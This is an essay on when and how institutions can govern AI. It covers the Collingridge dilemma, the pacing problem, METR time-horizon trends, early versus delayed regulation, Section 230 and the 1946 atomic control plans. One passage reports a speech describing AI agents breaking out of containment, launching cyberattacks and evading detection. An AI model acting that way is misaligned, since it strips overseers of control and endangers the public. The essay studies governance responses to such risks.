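# Governing transformative technology over the long term: can institutions keep control as AI develops?

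## The problem of timing

A legislature that regulates artificial intelligence (AI) must write its law for a technology that will have changed before the law takes effect. The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Legislators who act at once must guess at harms that nobody has yet seen. If they wait until they know more, businesses may have built products and budgets around the technology by then and will resist regulation.

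The problem of when to govern a technology is older than AI. Governance here means the laws, treaties, agencies, company rules and customs that steer how people build and use a technology. Atomic energy, genetic engineering and ozone-destroying chemicals each raised a version of the problem in the twentieth century. AI leaves less time to respond, because companies release new models every few months while parliaments work at about the same speed as before. Two ideas dominate writing on the subject, the Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem, and authors often confuse them.

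### Ignorance early, entrenchment late

David Collingridge, of the Technology Policy Unit at Aston University in England, set out the dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He reasoned that to avoid a technology's harms, a society must know that it has or will have them, and must still be able to change the technology. These conditions tend to hold at different times. At the start, people could control the technology, but they know too little about its social consequences to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

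More research does not fully remove the early ignorance about a technology's effects, because many social harms depend on what millions of people do with it and what they stop doing because of it. No laboratory test can show that in advance. The evidence comes from wide use, which also makes the technology expensive to change. But Genus and Stirling point out that people may know little about how a new technology works and still know a good deal about the kind of decision they face. For instance, a system of many small units is easier to change than a few huge plants with specialised, costly infrastructure. This is a reason to study older technologies when thinking about AI. Their history may show which arrangements people managed to correct, though it does not predict what AI will do.

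Entrenchment works through a simpler mechanism. People and institutions adjust their behaviour around a technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes how groups with an interest in keeping the technology grow up around it and obstruct control. The end state is lock-in, in which an early choice has become too hard to reverse even if everyone knows of a better one. This can happen without lobbying. A hospital that has retrained its staff on one software system faces the expense of switching even if the vendor has no political influence. Lobbying makes matters worse because firms with a great deal at stake have more reason to influence a rule than consumers who each have a little at stake, a point that Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) take from the economist George Stigler in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*.

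Short-termism, which means giving far more weight to results due before the next election or earnings report than to later ones, worsens both halves of the dilemma. Early in a technology's life, a rule has immediate drawbacks, while the harm it prevents may fall in somebody else's term of office. Once the technology has spread, reversing course also has immediate drawbacks. A politician or executive with a short horizon therefore has a reason to delay action at every stage, even once the evidence is good.

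Collingridge argued that controlling a technology late is expensive and slow, though how expensive and how slow varies greatly between technologies. He did not claim that late control is impossible, and he proposed ways to keep decisions correctable.

### How the pacing problem differs

The pacing problem is that law tends to change more slowly than the technology it governs. Carvão and colleagues, who cite a 2011 work by Gary Marchant and others for the idea, describe it as legal institutions' structural inability to keep up. Some writers treat it as a restatement of Collingridge's point. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Ali, 2026) credits the pacing problem to Collingridge and Marchant together.

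The Collingridge dilemma is about when to act, and the pacing problem is about how fast rules can follow. Either can occur alone. If a technology stopped changing on the day it went on sale but its harms took thirty years to appear, lawmakers could easily keep pace with it, yet they would still face the Collingridge dilemma in full. If everyone knew a technology's harms beforehand but engineers redesigned it every six months in ways the statute's wording didn't cover, the law would still lag behind.

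The two problems need different remedies. Passing laws faster does not help a parliament that cannot tell what it should forbid, and better forecasting does little for one that needs three years to pass a bill. AI seems to present both problems. Carvão and colleagues report the view that generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, spread faster than policy developed, and that many of its risks became apparent only after wide deployment.

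### What keeping control requires

To keep control of a technology, an institution must be able to see what developers are building, set limits, enforce them, and revise them when they become outdated. An institution can have only some of these powers. For example, an agency with inspectors and heavy fines but no power to amend its rules will keep enforcing limits that no longer make sense.

AI development is harder to inspect than a power station because the software is on a company's own computers, and the company controls most of the access. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, sent four researchers to spend 11 weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They concluded in November 2026 that AI development there was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly with the help of AI models. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community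 is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), outside evaluators still get access only as company policies allow, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. The public therefore could not check METR's conclusion.

Setting a limit requires a body with the authority to do so and a workable description of what the limit covers. Much AI policy concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time. Because this definition is relative, a model can leave the category without changing. Lawmakers who want something countable often use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that a developer uses to train a model. Developers can estimate that number before training begins, but they learn what a model can do only by testing it afterwards. Training compute therefore partly addresses the problem of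 setting limits before a technology's effects are known, although it measures an input rather than harm.

Enforcing a limit means that breaking it has consequences the developer cannot waive. Without such consequences, the limit is only a statement of the developer's intent and will stop holding if that intent changes.

The pacing problem most directly affects the power to revise rules. Revision can loosen a rule or tighten it, since experience may show the rule to be too strict as easily as too lax. Legislators often provide for revision with a review clause, which requires someone to re-examine a rule at set times. How often reviews should happen depends on how fast the technology changes.

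### How far AI moves while a law is in preparation

The most widely cited measure of AI's pace is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system is predicted to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the system runs unattended. AI systems usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

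Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over *t* months. The AI Act took 40 months to go from proposal to entry into force. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks the best model can do would double about 11 times in that period, a factor of roughly 2,000. If the best model could do one-hour tasks when the Act was proposed, the best model when it entered into force could do 2,000-hour tasks, about a year of full-time work. Between yearly reviews, task length would double 3.3 times, a factor of 10.

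This calculation is hypothetical because it applies today's rate to a period when progress was slower. METR (2026) published several earlier estimates in January, and the result depends heavily on which one the calculation uses.

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth over 40 months | Growth over 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, models from 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | about 74-fold | about 3.6-fold |
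| METR, models since 2023 | 131 days | about 630-fold | about 7-fold |
| METR, models since 2024 | 89 days | about 13,000-fold | about 17-fold |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | about 3.6 months | about 2,000-fold | about 10-fold |

Small differences in the doubling time produce large differences in the total, and the doubling time depends partly on which tasks METR includes. An older set of tasks gave 109 days rather than 89. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. That is reassuring about the trend, but over 40 months, a shift of up to 10% in a doubling time of 3.6 months could still turn the factor of 2,000 into anything from about 1,100 to about 5,200. The horizons themselves are less certain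 than the trend, since a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way.

Equal proportional gains in time horizon also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for an AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes by METR's estimate, so part of the rapid growth since then was in the range where gains were easier.

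METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They come with clear instructions, and a computer can score most of them. AI has progressed fastest on work of this kind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a machine can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

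Records from inside the companies give lower figures. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that AI systems reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while extrapolations from benchmarks imply horizons more than 30 times as long. He also argues that the gap is widening. Even so, the growth is real. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. By October the agents also succeeded on 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, so the length of task they could complete at March's success rate had more than doubled in seven months. Doubling in seven months is therefore a lower bound, and it is close to the slowest trend in the table, which still gives growth of more than fiftyfold over 40 months.

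Nobody knows whether the present rate of AI progress will last. Naam compares METR's judgment that AI-assisted research explains most of Anthropic's recent acceleration with an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of it to faster growth in spending and other inputs. Progress that depends on spending should slow when spending growth slows, but if AI is improving AI, progress could speed up further, and a law that assumes a steady rate would become outdated sooner than its drafters planned.

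These figures indicate how soon a rule, or a test it relies on, may become outdated. METR released an enlarged set of test tasks in January 2026, and by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours on that set were unreliable because the models had come too close to the top of the scale. A statute that had named those tests as its safety check would have needed amending within four months. The figures do not measure danger, however. A model with ten times the horizon is not ten times as dangerous, and a model might help someone do serious harm through a task that takes an expert an hour.

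The table also bears on how often to review the rules. The fastest and slowest trends differ by a factor of about 180 over 40 months, but only by a factor of about 5 over a single year. A legislature that reviews its rules every year can therefore misjudge the pace of AI badly and still not be far wrong by the next review.

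## The case for setting rules early and the case for waiting

Yearly reviews are only useful once there is a rule to review, and a legislature has to decide whether to write one while it still knows little about the technology. Advocates of early rules mostly argue that technologies become hard to change, while advocates of waiting argue that early laws are often wrong and become hard to change as well. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether a bad technology or a bad law would be harder to get rid of.

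### Why first choices may count for more

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1986; first published 1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner compared new technologies to acts of a legislature, because both create a framework that people live within for generations. He argued that people have by far the most freedom to choose when they first introduce a technique. Equipment, investment and habit then fix the choice, and the original flexibility "vanishes for all practical purposes".

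Winner gives the example of a tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed from the late 1940s. It cost more than $50,000 and saved five to seven dollars a ton over picking by hand, so it suited only very large farms. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, although the harvest grew, and by the late 1970s the machines had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Nobody seems to have intended these losses. A group representing farm workers eventually sued the university for spending public money on research that benefited a few private interests, but by then most growers had left the business.

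The essay also contains evidence against Winner's stronger wording. Designers of buses, buildings and pavements had long shut out many disabled people, mostly through neglect. After disabled Americans organised in the 1970s, engineers and builders redesigned many of these things. The flexibility had not vanished, but recovering it took a political movement. Another of Winner's examples shows that people can undo a technical choice and still be left with its consequences. In the 1880s, the owner of a Chicago factory installed moulding machines to break the skilled workers' union, although the machines made worse castings at a higher cost than the old process. The factory gave them up after three years, but the union had gone by then.

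The historian Thomas P. Hughes argued that technologies gain what he called "technological momentum" as they age. People can decide fairly freely what to use a young technology for, but as it matures and more of society comes to depend on it, they increasingly adapt to it instead. Large technical systems become especially hard to steer. Hughes was looking for a middle way between the belief that society controls technology, which he thought better described a technology's early years, and the belief that technology drives society, which he thought better described its later ones.

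In a 1989 article, the economist W. Brian Arthur explained how ordinary buying decisions can cause lock-in. Some technologies have increasing returns, which means each new user makes them more attractive to the next. Users learn from one another, suppliers produce compatible parts, and training becomes easier to find. When two such technologies compete, a few chance events early on can decide which one dominates the market, and it may not be the better one.

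The philosopher William MacAskill applies the same pattern to institutions and values in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* and calls it early plasticity and later rigidity. The United States Constitution is one of his examples. The states ratified eleven amendments in the first six years after it took effect in 1789 and have ratified only one since 1971.

### Lock-in in a simple model

The Pólya urn, a standard model in probability theory, shows how much an early push can matter. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The colours stand for two competing technologies, and each draw stands for a new user who copies a randomly chosen earlier user.

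Suppose the urn holds *N* balls and a share *r* of them is red. The next draw adds a red ball with probability *r*, so the expected number of red balls becomes *rN* + *r* out of *N* + 1, which is still a share of *r*. The expected final share of red therefore equals the current share. With one ball of each colour, that share is 1/2, and adding one red ball raises it to 2/3. With 50 of each colour, adding one red ball raises it only to 51/101, or about 50.5%. Raising it to 2/3 would require adding 50 red balls.

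The range of likely outcomes also narrows as the number of balls grows. With one ball of each colour, every final share of red between 0 and 100% is equally likely, and one extra red ball raises the chance of a red majority from 50% to 75%. With 50 of each, the final share of red has about a 95% chance of lying between 40% and 60%, and one extra red ball raises the chance of a red majority only to about 54%.

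Someone who adds a ball at the start has seen no draws, while someone who waits until there are 50 balls of each colour has seen 98. The urn therefore also illustrates Collingridge's point that people know little about a technology early on, although the draws show only which colour is popular, not whether it does harm.

The model cannot prove that early action has an advantage, because its rules build that advantage in. In one respect it also exaggerates lock-in, because nobody empties the urn, whereas real industries sometimes abandon a technology and start again. Some choices about AI, such as which company's model to use, come up again every few months, while data centres and statutes last for years.

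### What waiting is worth

In *The Value of Waiting*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Will Rinehart (2025) applies the financial concept of a real option to regulation. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. A company unsure of demand may do better to hold on to a building site than to build on it, because it can then build only if customers appear. Regulators who wait a year can likewise still regulate, with another year's evidence, and they avoid the expense of regulating if the danger turns out to be imaginary. Rinehart concludes that waiting is often the best response when law falls behind a new technology.

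He denies that waiting leaves AI ungoverned. He counts more than 500 US federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI, in addition to consumer protection law, product recalls and the courts. He also admits that waiting forces companies to plan without knowing what the rules will be.

Regulators who wait lose part of their ability to act later if businesses come to depend on the technology in the meantime. Rinehart responds to people who worry about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, by arguing that detection matters more than prevention. This works only for harms that somebody can still stop after detecting them. Detection also requires access to the inside of AI companies, which outside evaluators still get only on the companies' terms.

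In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, the lawyers Dickinson and Frazier (2025) focus on the problems that arise when legislatures hurry. Businesses reorganise around a new statute, and people who make a living from compliance gain an interest in keeping it, so a badly designed law can survive through inertia. One of their examples is a Californian flammability rule for furniture fabric, which effectively became a national standard and spread potentially toxic flame retardants before people understood the health risks. For AI, they criticise laws that use training compute to single out the largest models. As developers use more compute, ordinary models exceed the threshold, and rules that legislators meant for a few extreme cases apply to many.

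Dickinson and Frazier prefer the common law, in which judges apply general standards such as reasonable care to one dispute at a time. If a chatbot defames someone, a court can extend existing defamation law to its maker. Lawsuits also reveal facts about failures that no legislator could have predicted.

But a court can usually award damages only after someone has been harmed and can show who caused it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI harms are hard to trace to a particular design choice, and that responsibility may lie with the model's developer, the company that built an application on it, the organisation that deployed it or the user. The common law is therefore better suited to frequent, traceable injuries than to a rare catastrophe. Dickinson and Frazier accept that new, systemic risks may call for narrow and temporary statutes.

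The economist Carlota Perez's work offers a historical argument for waiting, though that was not its purpose. *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) divides each technological revolution since the late eighteenth century into two periods. Investors first pour money into a technology that existing institutions are poorly suited to, and later its benefits spread through the economy. Societies rebuild their institutions around the midpoint, typically after a financial crash. If AI follows this pattern, detailed rules written now are for an economy that is about to change. However, the rebuilding in Perez's account follows a crisis, so it hardly shows that societies can wait without serious harm. Each revolution also took about half a century, which gave institutions decades to adjust.

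### What each side assumes

A simple calculation shows where the two sides differ. Suppose that an early rule costs 10 units whether or not the technology turns out to be harmful. Lawmakers who wait pay nothing if it is harmless. If it is harmful, which has probability *p*, they pay for late control and society suffers the damage done in the meantime. Acting early is cheaper on average if

early cost < *p* × (late cost + damage meanwhile).

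If acting early costs 10 and *p* = 0.2, the break-even point for the combined cost of late control and damage is 10 / 0.2 = 50. If late control would cost 30 and the damage would be 10, the expected cost of waiting is 0.2 × 40 = 8, so lawmakers should wait. If the damage would be 40 instead, the expected cost of waiting is 0.2 × 70 = 14, so they should act early.

This calculation already includes the value of the option to wait. In four cases out of five the technology is harmless and waiting saves 10 units, which is worth 8 on average. In the fifth case, a lawmaker who has waited loses 50 units instead of the 10 lost by acting early, and one-fifth of that difference is also 8.

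The calculation overstates the case for early action because it assumes the early rule is completely effective. If the rule prevents only half of the loss, the break-even point doubles to 100. If there is also a 30% chance that lawmakers get the rule wrong and must spend 20 units correcting it, the expected early cost rises by 6 units and the break-even point rises to 160.

| Probability of harm | Break-even loss if the rule is fully effective | If it prevents half the loss | If it prevents half and may need a costly correction |
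|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,200 |
| 5% | 200 | 400 | 640 |
| 20% | 50 | 100 | 160 |
| 50% | 20 | 40 | 64 |

Opponents of early rules tend to assume a low *p*. Rinehart calls the gravest AI risks speculative. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio argued in September 2026 that recent events had made this view outdated. He described leading companies' AI agents breaking out of containment, launching cyberattacks and trying to avoid detection. Incidents like these show that agents can act dangerously against instructions. They also raise the probability of a much larger disaster, though nobody can calculate with confidence by how much.

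Reversibility matters as much as probability. Advocates of early action expect a high late cost because they assume the technology will be hard to change, while advocates of waiting expect a high correction cost because they assume the law will be hard to change. In the 20% row of the table, cutting the correction cost from 20 units to 2 lowers the break-even point from 160 to 106. The late cost can at least be studied historically, and the legal scholar Edward Parson has given an account of when control succeeds.

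The calculation is harder to rely on when a harm would be permanent, because a large enough loss can favor acting even if it is very unlikely. If the loss is 100,000 units, a probability of one in a thousand gives an expected loss of 100, ten times the cost of acting. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) compare waiting for certainty to buying home insurance once there is smoke in the kitchen. But this reasoning would justify almost any rule against any imaginable disaster, and a mistaken rule can also do permanent harm, such as by delaying a medicine that would have saved lives. The comparison with insurance is most persuasive for low-cost precautions, and MacAskill and Moorhouse say that much of the preparation they recommend would cost little if it proved unnecessary.

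A legislature can also reassess every year whether restraint is worthwhile. Restraint may not be worthwhile at first but become so later, which is consistent with the claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that slowing AI down in 2023 made little sense.

### Section 230: an early rule that lasted

The United States Congress made an early choice about the internet when it passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which became law on 8 February 1996 (Larson, 2026, *Law that built the internet turns 30*) and is still in force. Section 230 shields online platforms from liability for what their users post and lets them moderate those posts in good faith.

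Congress wrote Section 230 in response to a 1995 case in which a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of its users' posts, partly because Prodigy moderated them. The law's authors, Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, assumed that services would stop moderating if it exposed them to lawsuits. They also assumed that the person who posts something should answer for it, and Wyden still defends the law on that ground in KLCC's *Wyden remains in support of Section 230* (2026). Critics cited by The Washington Times (2026) say platforms have since changed from "dumb pipe" carriers into sophisticated operations whose algorithms can increase harm. This criticism is only partly fair, because Congress wrote the law for services that moderate and never assumed they were all passive carriers. But in 1996 moderating mostly meant deleting posts, and few people imagined software that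 chooses what each of a billion users sees.

Courts soon read the law broadly. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected a service even after someone had told it that a post was defamatory. Other courts followed this reading, although a narrower one was available. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, wrote that the law must protect websites from costly legal battles as well as from liability. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) still relies on that passage. The social media industry grew under Section 230's protection.

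Congress has made one substantial cut to Section 230, a 2018 law that removed its protection in some cases involving sex trafficking. Many legislators dislike Section 230, but other attempts to change it have mostly failed because its opponents want opposite things and no majority has formed behind a replacement. EMARKETER's *Section 230 reform gains momentum as legal and political pressure mounts* explains that Democrats want platforms to moderate more, while Republicans complain that Section 230 allows political censorship.

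Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham have introduced a bill that would repeal Section 230 two years after the bill becomes law, according to *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025), from Durbin's office. Larson writes that the aim is to force a renegotiation. The bill would in effect add an expiry date about thirty years after Section 230 was passed. In 2026 the bill was still awaiting action by a Senate committee, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. ConsumerAffairs' *Can Congress do something to stop online scams?* reports that a narrower House bill of September 2026, which would make platforms verify their advertisers, had not reached a floor vote by 29 October.

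While Congress stalled, judges began to narrow Section 230. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled in litigation over the design of social media that the law is a defence against liability but gives no immunity from being sued. Under the opinion, published by FindLaw, Meta cannot appeal on this point until the trial court has finished. Masnick and Beadon, in *Section 230*, a collection of posts on Techdirt, object that the law's whole value lay in getting bad lawsuits dismissed as early as possible. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) notes that the judges did not decide whether Section 230 covers the claims themselves. Juries are already hearing such claims. In March 2026 one found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $3 million to a young woman who blamed them for her social media addiction, according to Axios' *Meta,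 others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits* (2026).

The wording of Section 230 has therefore stayed almost the same for thirty years, while its effect first grew and then shrank. This complicates Dickinson and Frazier's contrast between rigid statutes and adaptable courts, because here the courts adapted how they applied a statute. It took them decades, and neither companies nor injured users could predict the result. But Section 230 also supports Dickinson and Frazier, because without it judges would have worked out the duties of platforms case by case under the common law.

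The law's defenders think Congress got it right. EFF's *On Its 30th Birthday, Section 230 Remains The Lynchpin For Users’ Speech* (2026) argues that the law protects users' speech by protecting the companies that carry it. Wyden, quoted in the Columbia Journalism Review, calls the law "just as necessary today" as in 1996. Without it, a platform that moderated content could face years of expensive litigation even if it won every case.

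Whether this counts as lock-in depends on whether anyone knows of a better law. Defenders of Section 230 deny that there is one, and opponents cannot agree on what it would be. The law's survival is good evidence that early rules last, but much weaker evidence that they are mistakes. It also shows that a law that lifts a burden from an industry can be as hard to amend as one that imposes restrictions.

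### Early steps that can be reversed

A third group of writers would act early but choose measures that are easy to reverse. Bengio and colleagues call the problem this group is trying to solve an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Policymakers may entrench ineffective rules if they act on thin evidence, or leave society exposed if they wait for proof.

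Evidence is slow to arrive partly because some harms appear only when people use the technology. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which language models that developers had adjusted to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. Evidence is also scarce because companies withhold much of it, including what went wrong in development and how their models did in internal tests. Waiting will not produce that evidence unless somebody makes the companies disclose it.

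There is therefore a case for adopting reporting rules first. They impose little burden compared with a ban or a licensing system, legislators can drop them without much loss, and they give everyone a better estimate of *p*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers, recommends that policymakers set up reporting systems of this kind. Most of these systems are too new for anyone to judge how well they work. Dickinson and Frazier warn that disclosure creates only an appearance of oversight if an agency lacks the expertise to evaluate what companies send it.

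Collingridge's remedies apply to technologies as well as to laws. He wanted societies to make decisions that would do little harm if they proved wrong. In Genus and Stirling's account, one remedy was to keep several technical options open, so that nobody depends on a single one. Another was to prefer error-tolerant technologies, where people can discover and fix mistakes quickly and lose little by them. He also wanted a low "control cost", his term for the cost of applying a remedy to a decision that proves mistaken. If nobody knows the control cost in advance, he advised choosing options with low fixed costs, because there is less to write off. The drawback is that small, flexible systems give up economies of scale.

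He also warned of a "hedging circle". Energy planners assume generous growth in demand, just in case, and build enough power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand grows as forecast, and expansion looks like the safe choice again.

Frontier AI does poorly by these standards. Bengio and colleagues report that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and that, on current trends, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A few models support applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one flaw can spread to all of them. Repairs after deployment disrupt the services that rely on the model. Collingridge would advise ensuring, before a hospital or bank builds its systems around one model, that it can switch to another.

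His remedies can conflict with one another. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, it keeps options open by giving users an alternative to the large companies' services. But anyone can then copy and modify the model, and if it proves dangerous, the developer cannot correct the error by recalling it.

If legislators must legislate at all, Dickinson and Frazier would have them keep the decision open with sunset clauses, under which a law expires unless the legislature renews it. They also recommend mandatory reviews of whether a law worked, and sunrise clauses, which delay a law until, for instance, the agency in charge has the expertise to enforce it. They doubt that legislators will use these tools, because voters reward visible action more than patient revision. Sunset clauses also allow opponents to end a law that works just by blocking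 its renewal.

In *Adaptive AI Laws*, the law professor Martin Skladany proposes that legislators pass laws now that would take effect only if particular things happen. These laws might provide extra unemployment benefits if job losses mount, or impose stricter safety duties once models reach a given level of ability. This would remove much of the delay between a harm and the response to it. But somebody has to choose the measurement that triggers each law, and METR's experience in 2026 shows that a test can go out of date within months. Skladany replies that legislators could amend the triggers, but the record of Section 230 gives little reason to expect that they would.

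Another argument for waiting is that future institutions may have AI advisers far better than any expert alive today, so perhaps they should deal with the hardest problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait. They expect that AI able to do research will eventually compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, and they think this is more likely than not to begin this century. Searching for new drugs by hand today will achieve little if AI soon does it much faster, and nanotechnology will probably arrive late enough for better advisers to help with it.

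Other problems would arrive before AI could help solve them. A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country, and would then control the more powerful systems that came later. Some decisions also set precedents that are hard to revisit. Governments are settling norms for autonomous weapons now, and the last major agreement on the use of outer space has stood nearly unchanged for almost 60 years. Treaties take years to negotiate, and better AI might not speed this up much, because people would still do the negotiating. Even when AI could give good advice, procurement and privacy rules may keep officials from consulting the best systems.

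Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will benefit from breaking them. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China each promising to respect the other's sovereignty and share the gains if it develops superintelligence first. A government with a 20% chance of winning everything should prefer a guaranteed 20% share, which is worth the same on average without the risk of ending up with nothing. Once one country has won, it no longer has a reason to make such a promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making these promises credible would be very difficult.

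## Atomic energy: the failed plan of 1946 and the treaty that followed

In 1946, ten months after American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United States offered to hand the technology to an international body. The bombings had shown everyone what the technology could do, but it was still young, and the United States held the few bombs in existence. Atomic energy was therefore a rare case in which both of Collingridge's conditions for control held at once.

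### Why inspection alone seemed too weak

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee under Dean Acheson to study the international control of atomic energy. The committee brought in five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, a former head of a federal power agency, and including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They wrote their plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), in little more than seven weeks, and it became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

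Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reproduces the consultants' objections to the obvious proposal, which was to outlaw the bomb and send inspectors to check compliance. They first point out that peaceful and military atomic work are much the same until a late stage. If countries may run their own plants for peaceful purposes, only their word prevents them from making bombs. Their rivals will doubt that word and so have a reason to start secret programmes of their own.

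Inspectors would also have to watch every step from the mine to the weapon. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, a factory that separates the explosive form of uranium from the rest. Inspectors would need to check people as well as instruments, including where scientists worked, and few able scientists would want to be inspectors. They would also fall behind the science, a difficulty that decades later became known as the pacing problem, because they could not look for a process they had never heard of.

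The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant capable of producing bomb material. Countries could still do research and generate power, using fuel from the Authority. Inspection would be much simpler because any national plant of that kind would break the rules whatever its purpose, whereas under a ban inspectors would have to work out what the plant's owners intended. The Authority would do its own research, so that its staff knew as much as anyone trying to deceive them. It would also spread its plants across many countries. If a government seized the plants on its soil, this would alarm the others, and they could respond using the plants on theirs.

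The plan had a technical weakness because it relied partly on "denaturing", which meant adding something to reactor fuel to make it very hard to use in a bomb. Less than two weeks after the report came out, General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb programme, had called leading scientists together to reassess how much safety this offered (Department of State, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, 1946). Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the negotiations written with AI in mind, judge that the hope placed in denaturing was misguided and that people could plausibly have seen this at the time.

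### Baruch, Gromyko and the vote

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the United Nations, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report, so he changed it. In his speech of 14 June 1946 (reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he called for swift and certain punishment of violators and said that no country should be able to veto it, although the United Nations Charter gave five powers, including the Soviet Union, a veto over such penalties. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Baruch also left more of the mining and refining to private industry. He included what amounts to a review clause, under which the Authority's members would keep re-examining the line between dangerous and harmless activities as science advanced.

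Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a proposal to ban the possession, production and use of atomic weapons. He wanted countries to consider enforcement only after the ban was in place, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main safeguard | International ownership of mines and dangerous plants | International management of dangerous plants, backed by punishment | A ban on atomic weapons |
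| First major step | Survey and control of uranium and thorium | Survey of uranium and thorium | Destruction of all bombs within three months |
| When the US gives up its bombs | Late, on a timetable still to be negotiated | Once the control system is working | Within the same three months |
| Response to a violation | Early warning, then action by other countries | Penalties that no country can veto | Penalties under each country's own law |

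On 30 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report based on Baruch's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) called it a historic agreement in which the veto was the only major point of difference. Gromyko had accepted that inspectors could make day-to-day decisions by majority vote. But the report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet veto prevented its adoption (Wilson Center, *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*).

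The veto probably deserved less attention than Baruch gave it. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, observed that if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by going to war, and no Security Council vote would stop them. By then Baruch had stressed the issue so much in public that he had little room to compromise.

### Who gives up what first

The order of steps was a more serious obstacle. The United States had the bombs, while the Soviet Union's main advantage was secrecy, since the Americans did not know how far its atomic programme had advanced or how much uranium it had. Each country would have to give up its advantage before it could be sure the other would do the same.

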